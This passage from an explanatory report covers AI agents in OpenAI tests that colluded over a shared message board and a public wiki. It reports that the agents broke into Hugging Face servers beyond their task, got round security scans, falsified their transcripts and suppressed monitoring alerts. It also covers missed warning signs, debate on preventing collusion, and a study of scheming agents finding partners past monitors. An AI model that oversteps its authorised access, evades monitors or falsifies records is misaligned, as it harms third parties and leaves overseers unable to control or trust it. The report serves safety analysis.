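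Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, then took their silence as consent. Elsewhere, an agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

A veto could also limit harm. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask a real researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

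Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded by adopting digital signatures, a standard way to check that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

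### Agents that risked their own tasks

The agents could answer some questions only with an experiment that might ruin the run of the agent that tried it. Agents with little budget left had less to lose, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find them and persuade them to volunteer.

One volunteer agent tried to force its own environment to restart and promised to report the result, but never did. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the volunteer was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The volunteer's transcript does end right after the experiment. On the evening of 9 July, an agent called off a different series of tests because the volunteers had stopped responding. Seven agents had stopped running in the preceding five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that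 the tests were the cause.

Recruiters pressured agents that hesitated. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. It gave in after another agent told it that its score was already lost but the result could save hundreds. Even an agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, after reasoning that its prospects were close to zero anyway.

This willingness had limits. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its own answer, because it thought the risk to its result outweighed what the others would learn. Many volunteers also believed their own tasks were already lost, so they were often giving up less than it appears.

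### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even in a very long run. The agents built modified versions of many target programs, learned part of how the grading process worked, and developed tools to falsify records of their actions. Toward the end, they gained administrator access to the software store. No one has compared the group's results with what a lone agent can do in the same time, so the judgment is based on the investigators' reading of the transcripts.

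Different agents supplied different parts of the attack on Hugging Face. The board's founder wanted a restricted dataset and asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. A day later, another agent found some that people had left exposed on the internet and posted them for everyone. On 11 July, the same agent discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, a second agent reproduced the finding and shared it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

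OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to one process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

None of this is known to have helped the agents pass the test. They found nothing at Hugging Face that let them fool the grader. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the leaders of the attack, stopped running at about the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down.

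Agents can also build on one another's work without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier group had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access to the store. From there they reached other parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### What the agents tried to hide, and from whom

The agents often tried to get past automated checks. In their chains of thought, they discussed how to avoid security scans at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a scan was blocking their next step. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts.

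Some agents succeeded in falsifying their transcripts on a small scale. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that show false output or a different command from the one the agent ran. All the cases the investigators found were obvious tests, but they say they might have missed subtler ones. They found no agent that managed to alter its earlier records.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts.

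According to both reports, the agents gave little thought to deceiving people. The clearest examples of deception are the bland, misleading labels that agents attached to harmful changes in Hugging Face's code and data. The agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their chains of thought, where they often stated plainly that the attack was outside the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

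The agents also made little effort to disguise their messages. They wrote their posts in clipped, technical English full of abbreviations, which a patient reader could follow. Their files were harder to recover because the agents compressed them and sent them in pieces for convenience, but Wijk and colleagues could reassemble most of them. Only 28 of more than 5,800 files were in a format that indicates encryption.

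The incident does not show that the agents were honest with people, because none of them reported the attack to a human. Between three and six considered alerting somebody, but none did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but it told no one. The agents expected a machine to judge them, so the incident is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had expected a person to judge them.

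### How complete the record is

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose, and concentrated on the last week. It did not cover the notes from May or the break-in of 19 July. It also did not examine how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have gone on to do something worse.

The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger one. To test the final set of about 1,300, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another 6 to a likely author, but could not place the remaining one. They conclude that the agents in their set account for well over 95% of the activity on the board. "Well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone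 supports, because with one miss in 100, the true share of missing messages could be as high as about 5%.

Some agents also communicated through other channels, inside the store and on outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unapproved messages that passed through the store, and the investigators found little that contradicts this. However, they could not run the internal research model, and they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

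OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and commented on drafts. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They admit that in some of their decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. Even so, they published several findings unfavorable to OpenAI, including the false entries in its transcripts.

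### The German wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the other case by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, which led them to DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were doing a web research test, so they had some internet access, but OpenAI had not meant them to write to other people's sites.

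The agents posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 made-up names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They exchanged test answers, as well as ideas for getting around their restrictions, attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators. Other counts are lower, probably because they cover different dates and edits.

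De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, describe how agents helped each other on a test. Each agent had to find a number on a public statistics site and, after a pause, answer a slightly altered version of the question. It faced five or six such rounds. Many agents took the same test at slightly different times. An agent that had reached the fourth question wrote the earlier questions and its answers on a page, and an agent still on the second could read them and prepare. Each agent typically stopped editing after about two hours, but the pages stayed up for days.

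This looks like an organised scheme, but De Marzo and colleagues show that much of the structure needs no organiser. An agent tended to write on whichever pages were most visible in the list of recent edits. They built a model in which each new arrival on a page either creates it, with probability 0.26, or picks one at random from the last 100 lines of that list. The model has no plan and no notion of what a page is about, yet it closely matches how the agents gathered:

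| Agents that met on a page | Share of pages, observed | Share of pages, model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Wording spread in the same way. Suppose that agents can write the fourth question as either "R4" or "#4". De Marzo and colleagues express the chance that an agent writes form A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

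where ρ is the share of A already on the page, μ_A is the chance that the agent writes A even when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the reverse. For terms that the agents had coined on the wiki, μ_A and μ_B added up to only 0.09 on average, so agents almost always copied what was in front of them.

Copying explains where the agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they phrased things, but not why they shared answers, and the sharing is what makes this cooperation. The study shows that a large group can develop common names, meeting places and conventions that no agent designed, so an orderly pattern is weak evidence of a leader.

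It is also unclear whether the cooperation helped. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) examined 510 groups of agents that received the same task at about the same time and found no robust link between how much a group coordinated and how much progress its members documented. The comparison could not measure whether the agents' answers were correct.

OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it, according to Reuters' sources cited in Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and did not belong in a report about it. Within days, researchers had found signs of OpenAI's agents on at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent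 hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more, so the list of known cases is probably incomplete.

### How close this comes to a plan in harmless pieces

Both episodes count as collusion because OpenAI had not approved the agents' goals. The July agents also did much of what a deliberate plan would require. They found partners, agreed on an aim, divided the work and combined the results within a few days, without a person organising them.

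The agents did not keep each step looking harmless. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduced parts of the incident, argues that some of the individual behaviours were not egregious and that the serious harm came from their combination across thousands of runs. That is true of early steps such as leaving a note in a software store or asking a stranger for ideas, but breaking into another company's servers is alarming by itself. Wijk and colleagues also checked a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended. A competent monitor could therefore have seen that something was wrong with a single agent without connecting the activity of 700.

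The wiki is closer in this respect, because a single post containing a statistic looks innocent. But the post's purpose was often written next to it, on a page anyone could read.

The agents divided their work mainly to get more done, and there is little sign that they did it to keep any one monitor from seeing all of it. One partial exception came from their belief that the grader would read each agent's transcript separately and reject any agent whose transcript showed that it had seen the flag improperly. So they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag, while agents whose transcripts were already compromised ran risky experiments for the rest. They were beginning to assign work according to what someone reading a single transcript would find, although they said so openly in their messages and chains of thought.

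## Why did nobody connect the warning signs in 2026?

Some people at OpenAI connected the warning signs, at least in part. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the software store as a message board, but let the test continue. The agents had made little effort to hide, so the question is who had the evidence and how they interpreted it.

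OpenAI gives the most detailed account of who knew what and when. The missed chances to connect the warning signs fit the three failures that could hide the $3,600 in payments: different parties held the records, nobody compared them, or nobody understood what they meant. OpenAI doesn't classify the events this way, and some fit more than one of the three.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or could have seen | Failure |
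|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent's note in the store asks others for a file | Not compared |
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not understood |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents using the board | Not understood |
| 4–6 July | The store fails, and staff find signs of a takeover | Not held together |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests | Not held together and not understood |
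| 8–13 July | Agents discuss their attack in their chains of thought | Not compared |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in, and OpenAI asks whether its own data is safe | Not held together |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | Not held together |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are looking at the same credentials | Link made |

### Notes that broke no lock

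OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, quotes the chain of thought behind the note of 12 May. In it, the agent considered that it "could communicate by uploading note". The agent's purpose was recorded in one place and the note in another, and OpenAI does not report that anyone looked at either at the time.

Security software would have had little to detect, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the store and they could post notes without exploiting any flaw. A shared login also makes it harder to tell which agent wrote each note. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in many training runs, but it doesn't say whether this run was one of them.

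After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the records of a training run that had contributed to the internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Anyone who counted all the cases together would have seen nothing unusual.

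By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The team therefore knew two of the most important facts more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI does not explain what the team concluded or whom it told.

The records from May also showed activity that more closely resembled the July break-in at Hugging Face. Agents had found login tokens that the company's users had left exposed, and on 26 May they used such tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the break-in, and it is unclear whether the team that noticed the internet access knew about the tokens.

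### An alert that staff traced to its source

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert after detecting a port sweep, in which a program tries many possible entrances to a network to see which are open. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

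OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Plausibly, because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, an agent that scans a network may seem only a little overeager. The clerk who sees $3,600 and assumes it is a bulk order makes the same kind of mistake. The responders here had even less excuse, because no one had asked the agents to talk to one another.

When the store failed late on 4 July, staff found an unauthorised user, unauthorised changes to the store and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or what the communication meant.

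By then, three groups of people each knew some of the relevant facts. The team in May knew about the board and the internet access, the on-call staff in June knew that agents were using the store to move through the network, and the leaders in July knew about the takeover. Together, these facts would have shown that agents in separate runs were sharing ways to get past their restrictions. Staff had kept the failed store's files, so anyone who thought to look for the messages could probably have found them.

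OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Even without knowledge of the board, this decision was questionable, because the leaders knew about the takeover. They repaired the software but kept testing agents that had learned to get around it. According to OpenAI, the internal research model had been in training while the first board and the internet access existed. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

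OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts the staff handled in those weeks, and a warning that looks obvious in hindsight may have been one of hundreds. A heavy load of alerts would be a better excuse in the case of the 12 May note, which perhaps nobody saw, than in late May and on 27 June, when people had already picked out the right activity and looked at it.

### Two companies, each with part of the evidence

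OpenAI lists no alert between the restart and 19 July. Its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests, so the agents discussed the attack openly in records that no monitor read. Hugging Face had detected an intruder but did not know who it was. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

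The alert of 19 July concerned unusual requests by accounts connected with the store. The agents responsible were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face, and OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the earlier break-in. OpenAI was somewhat lucky to get the alert. If the agents had left its systems alone after 13 July, the alert would not have come, and the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

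Responders also acted slowly compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 universal time, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert.

Responders then quickly linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in someone's account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the network name of OpenAI's store and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

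The two companies could connect the incidents because both had the same credentials in their records. They didn't need to understand what the agents wanted or how they had organised themselves. A plan made up of ordinary actions might not leave a shared item like this. Two companies could exchange all their records of routine payments or file edits and still have no obvious way to tell which ones belonged together.

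### Would the safeguards in OpenAI's products have caught it?

OpenAI argues that its products' several layers of protection, which it had not applied to these tests, would have connected the warning signs. It later tested some of them on the incident. The results are encouraging about the attack that took place, but much less so about a plan split into harmless pieces.

The simplest layer is a set of filters that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI reports that these filters would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But the assigned task was to break into software, and a filter that flags the task itself cannot distinguish an agent that follows the rules from one that cheats.

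Another layer is a product's setup, meaning the software around the model and the standing instructions it receives. A new OpenAI test measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's setup, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI reports a similar figure for its coding product, Codex, but calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the original rate.

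A reduction that large in how often agents misbehave would matter a great deal, but it would not help a monitor notice those that still do. A hundredfold reduction would turn the 700 agents in the attack into seven, but the real effect is hard to predict because most of the 700 joined after reading what others had found. With fewer agents willing to start, the attack might never have begun. But one agent that posts a discovery can be enough to draw in others, and a test of agents working alone would not measure that.

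The third safeguard is the closest to a monitor. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a second model reviews any tool call that needs special permission. It can block the call before it runs or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI does not say how many records it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions.

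A reviewer that flags most dangerous actions is enough to catch an agent that takes many of them, because the chance of at least one flag grows with the number of actions. If the reviewer catches each dangerous action 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will flag at least one of five 99% of the time. Errors that cluster would lower that figure, but an agent that breaks into one server after another gives the reviewer many chances to catch it.

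The same arithmetic shows why the result does not carry over to harmless-looking steps. If the reviewer cannot distinguish a step from ordinary work, it will flag that step only as often as it flags ordinary work by mistake. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance of flagging at least one of five steps is about 5%. The reviewer would flag an honest agent that took five similar steps just as often, so a flag would not be evidence of a plan.

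The reviewer also might not have examined the earliest signs. It looks only at calls that need special permission, and the first notes in the store needed no permission beyond the login OpenAI had provided. Most of the actions it flagged were probably things like running commands on another company's servers, which a reviewer can recognise as harmful without knowing about any other agent.

### A warning one day earlier

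OpenAI's strongest claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it was using by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if the system had been running in July. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing.

However, OpenAI knew what to look for by then, and during its investigation it had used the incident to make its monitors better at catching these types of behaviour. Testing a monitor on an incident that helped shape it is a useful check that the repair works, but it overstates how well the monitor would do on a new one. A fair test would use new cases and also report false alarms.

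On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, traced it to the message board and decided to let the agents carry on. They might have responded the same way to an earlier warning in July. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because it has also changed what responders must do when a serious alert arrives.

Agents may also attack the monitor itself. They obtained sensor credentials on 19 July, and a later disclosure describes more direct interference. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites this disclosure in a lawsuit against the company. A test that replays old records through a monitor assumes that agents would not have tampered with the monitor.

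### Critics of the response

The first complaints were about how little OpenAI disclosed. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the company's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

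In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to ask for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

The report of 26 August met many of these demands, but it also gave critics better evidence that OpenAI had missed its chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on the June alert and the team's observation in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate and noted that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. She added that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account, published in July, contained more technical evidence.

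OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could", which admits a mistake rather than only describing a possibility. OpenAI doesn't explain in either document why the on-call staff let the run continue. It says that it is still reviewing separately how it responds to incidents of this kind.

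### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also objects that OpenAI deliberately does research without the protections it builds into its products. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

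OpenAI describes the incident differently, as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, models that would not give up, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. But its own timeline weakens that defence. On 12 May, an agent that could not complete its task kept looking for a way around the problem and left a message for other agents. The combination in July would not have surprised anyone who had seen the records from May.

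Someone could foresee that the agents would communicate without foreseeing that they would break into another company, which they did partly through previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had reason to stop even without predicting the target or the method, because it had already found that its agents could take over a service meant to help contain them.

California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have discovered it only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and Hugging Face helped to make the connection the next day. OpenAI had learned about the break-in from Hugging Face's public disclosure, but did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

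In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, other companies and outside researchers could compare their own cases with at most a third of OpenAI's. The state is asking a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

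OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. His first point has some merit, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of their models hacking real systems during tests. But how common the problem is does not explain why OpenAI's staff left the agents running after finding the message board in June.

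## Why would separate agents help one another, and can they find partners?

The July agents had an obvious reason to help one another, since they were stuck on similar tasks and believed the same grader was blocking them. Other misaligned agents might have less in common, and researchers disagree about whether they would still cooperate. This matters because many plans for controlling AI rely on some AI systems to check others.

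Whether agents can find partners is easier to test. In experiments, some models found a partner in a conversation that monitors could read, but those agents had instructions to look for one.

### The case that designers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that people could safely use AI systems far more capable than themselves without trusting any one of them. In his proposal, some systems would answer questions and others would search those answers for errors and deception, so a false answer would get through only if the critics went along with it. Many people had dismissed such schemes because they assumed the systems would inevitably collude.

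Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that designers largely control. It is easiest for a few similar systems that communicate freely, watch one another over many rounds and can succeed even if some refuse to join. It becomes harder when there are many systems with different training, information and aims, when they can exchange little information, and when a single refusal ruins the plan. Drexler added that sensible engineering tends to create these harder conditions anyway, because a developer who wants reliable answers will consult several different systems, have others look for flaws in the results, and give each system only the information it needs.

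A deception can be much less likely to succeed if it needs every critic to join in. Suppose there are n critics, all of them must join, and each does so independently with probability q. The chance of success is then qⁿ. With twenty critics and q = 0.9, that is only 12%.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of colluding agents does not refute him. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested AI.

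Competition authorities fight cartels by offering immunity to the first firm that confesses, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues report that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They propose similar rewards for AI agents that report collusion, with the largest going to the earliest report. Such rewards work only if agents care about what the overseer can give or take away. Punishment is also hard to enforce against software, because a developer can release a slightly altered copy of a banned agent under a new name.

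### The case that capable agents would cooperate anyway

Critics of Drexler argue that if twenty systems much more capable than their overseers would all do better by cooperating, they will look for a way to do it, and that the overseers can't count on having thought of every way in advance.

Agents can have reason to help one another even if they don share a goal. Suppose that two agents want to use the same resources for different things, and that each values controlling them at 1 and being shut down at 0. If they defeat the overseer together and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, which is better than the 0 from being shut down. They would be indifferent only if each counted the other's victory as a loss of 1, making the expected value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Few pairs of agents would have goals so completely opposed.

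Defenders of Drexler's approach answer that people can make deals too. Agents with unrelated goals have no special reason to side with one another against humans, and an agent that partly shares human aims has a reason not to. The critics reply that a deal requires each side to predict whether the other will keep it, and that AI systems may predict one another much better than people can predict them.

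The critics' argument is strongest for copies of one model. An agent deciding whether to betray its copies can expect them to reason as it does, so if it stays loyal, they probably will too. In the calculation above, twenty AI critics that always decide alike would collude 90% of the time, not 12%. Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information. But he notes that this doesn't apply in the same way to copies with different information, and that designers can limit what copies tell one another.

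### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about what people will build. Drexler assumes that developers can and will use diverse systems with limited communication. His critics point out that companies deploy huge numbers of copies of the same model, connect them to the internet, and train even rival models on much the same text. The two sides also disagree about whether highly capable systems must have lasting goals. Drexler thinks a system can answer questions extremely well without pursuing anything in the wider world.

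The number of agents that a plan requires matters as much as their diversity. If each of twenty independent agents has a 10% chance of being willing to collude, there is a 61% chance that at least two will be willing. An arrangement that prevents plans requiring all twenty agents may therefore be useless against a plan that needs only two.

The July incident hardly tests Drexler's proposal, because OpenAI's test met almost none of his conditions. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran the same model, and they could follow one another's progress on a shared channel. The attack also didn't depend on any particular agent, so one agent's refusal to join made no difference. The incident is better evidence of what can happen when developers run many copies of a model without designing against collusion.

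### What the July agents had to gain

Besides an interest in the grader and in solutions, the AI model that Wijk and colleagues used to classify 100 agents joining the attack found several other motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
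| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis model classified about 60% of the agents as motivated mainly by the grader, and about 30% by solutions or records. The investigators left these classifications largely unchecked. They also found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying, so it may have made the agents look more public-spirited than they were.

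If the figures are roughly right, most of the agents did not need to be generous to help one another. A way to fool the grader would have helped all of them, and sharing it would not have made it less useful, so an agent that published one usually lost nothing and might get an improved version back.

Self-interest does not explain all the help agents gave one another. Some agents passed on their notes as their own runs were ending. Others arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, when they could no longer use it. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking from the group without contributing.

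Some agents also treated the others' behaviour as a reason to join in. One admitted that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents showed no comparable concern for the people running the test. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did. According to an AI model's analysis, they mostly thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, and they didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

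This silence is a problem for any plan that relies on agents to expose one another. But no one had asked these agents to monitor their peers, and the result may not apply to agents that have that job and an easy way to report.

### How training encouraged contact

OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through an official collaboration tool. An agent can use the tool to start several helpers, give each a part of the job and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes that agents learned from this training that working with others is useful, and that in rare cases they acted on this when the tool was switched off.

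The improvised contacts often began by accident. During training, an agent would write a note into a shared system, perhaps as a reminder to itself or to test what the system could do. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present and start using the same system to collaborate. OpenAI reports that training then reinforced this behaviour. Such training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever came before a high score, including steps the developer never intended.

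Agents developed a related habit in the same way. When they lacked a tool or internet access, they increasingly probed the systems around them for a workaround, and some earned a reward for it. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator access to the machine and changed the time.

OpenAI's review of one training run supports only part of its explanation. Serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during the run, but the overall rate stayed roughly flat. If training had simply taught agents to contact one another more often, the overall rate should have risen too. The results fit better with agents that were already making contact when the run began and learned to do more with it. A direct test would be to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and compare the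 two.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay written after the incident, treats the outcome as predictable. Developers train agents to coordinate on coding jobs that no single agent could easily do. Situations where coordination is welcome closely resemble those where it is not, so the essay expects it will be hard to give agents the ability to coordinate in one but not the other. It recommends studying the ability to coordinate separately from the inclination to do so. On this view, the July agents were so inclined to coordinate that they did so even though simple measures could have stopped them.

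One reader replied that developers could train models to avoid secret agreements in general. The reader admitted that this might make models refuse useful work, such as testing a system's security, because they would think they were conspiring against the system's owner. Such training might also have done little in July, when the agents hardly tried to hide their agreement from people. OpenAI plans to train agents to resist being led astray by messages from unverified channels.

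### Finding a partner in a monitored conversation

The July agents asked for help openly. Agents that expected others to report them would have to be more careful. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find a partner under those conditions.

In each trial, the researchers placed three, five or seven agents on a chat channel at a small fictitious company to discuss how to set up a payment system. Two agents, chosen at random, were "schemers". The researchers told each schemer that any number of the others, including none, might share its role. They told the ordinary agents nothing about schemers and instructed them to do their work and flag suspicious behaviour.

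In every round, each agent posted one public message and could update its private notes. Each schemer also had one chance to name the agent it believed to be its partner or declare that it had none. The trial succeeded if the schemers named each other within 15 rounds; they didn't have to do anything harmful together.

Some of the schemers received advice to signal discreetly through ordinary discussion of the task. The others had the same aim but no advice on how to achieve it. Two schemers that guessed at random among the N − 1 other agents would name each other with probability

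1 / (N − 1)².

Kaushik and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination of model, group size and instructions:

| Model | Advice on signalling | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90% | 83% | 60% |
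| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | – | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Only Gemini found partners without advice. Claude's private notes suggest that it often held back because it might be detected, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself. With advice, Claude did at least as well as Gemini in the larger groups, so it already had the ability to find partners. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, so differences of about ten points mean little.

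A schemer that always names somebody will sometimes be right by luck. To check for this, Kaushik and colleagues ran trials with three agents and only one schemer, so the correct answer was that it had no partner. The models differed substantially in how well they recognised this.

### How often monitors noticed

None of the ordinary agents flagged a schemer. Kaushik and colleagues also gave the conversations to dedicated monitors, which rated suspicion from 0 to 10. One type of monitor judged each message separately, one kept notes as the conversation went on, and one read the whole conversation afterwards. The researchers ran each type on all three models, for a total of nine monitors.

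With each monitor's threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary agents, the nine monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the successful Gemini pairs that had received no advice. A pair counted as caught if the monitor flagged at least one of its two agents. Pairs that had received advice were usually easier to catch. A Gemini monitor that read the whole conversation caught 82% of them, but only 22% of the pairs that had worked out their own approach.

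A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Kaushik and colleagues also measured how often each monitor scored a schemer above an ordinary agent, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the Gemini trials without advice, the nine monitors' results ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. Describing the schemers' strategies to the monitors raised the share of pairs they caught somewhat, to between 27% and 54%. The descriptions came from trials not used for testing.

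A false alarm rate of 5% would be hard to manage in practice. If a company ran 100 such channels with seven agents each, and only one channel contained a pair of schemers, the monitor would wrongly flag about 35 agents. Even the best of the original nine would probably miss the pair.

### Monitors that understand a hint but hesitate

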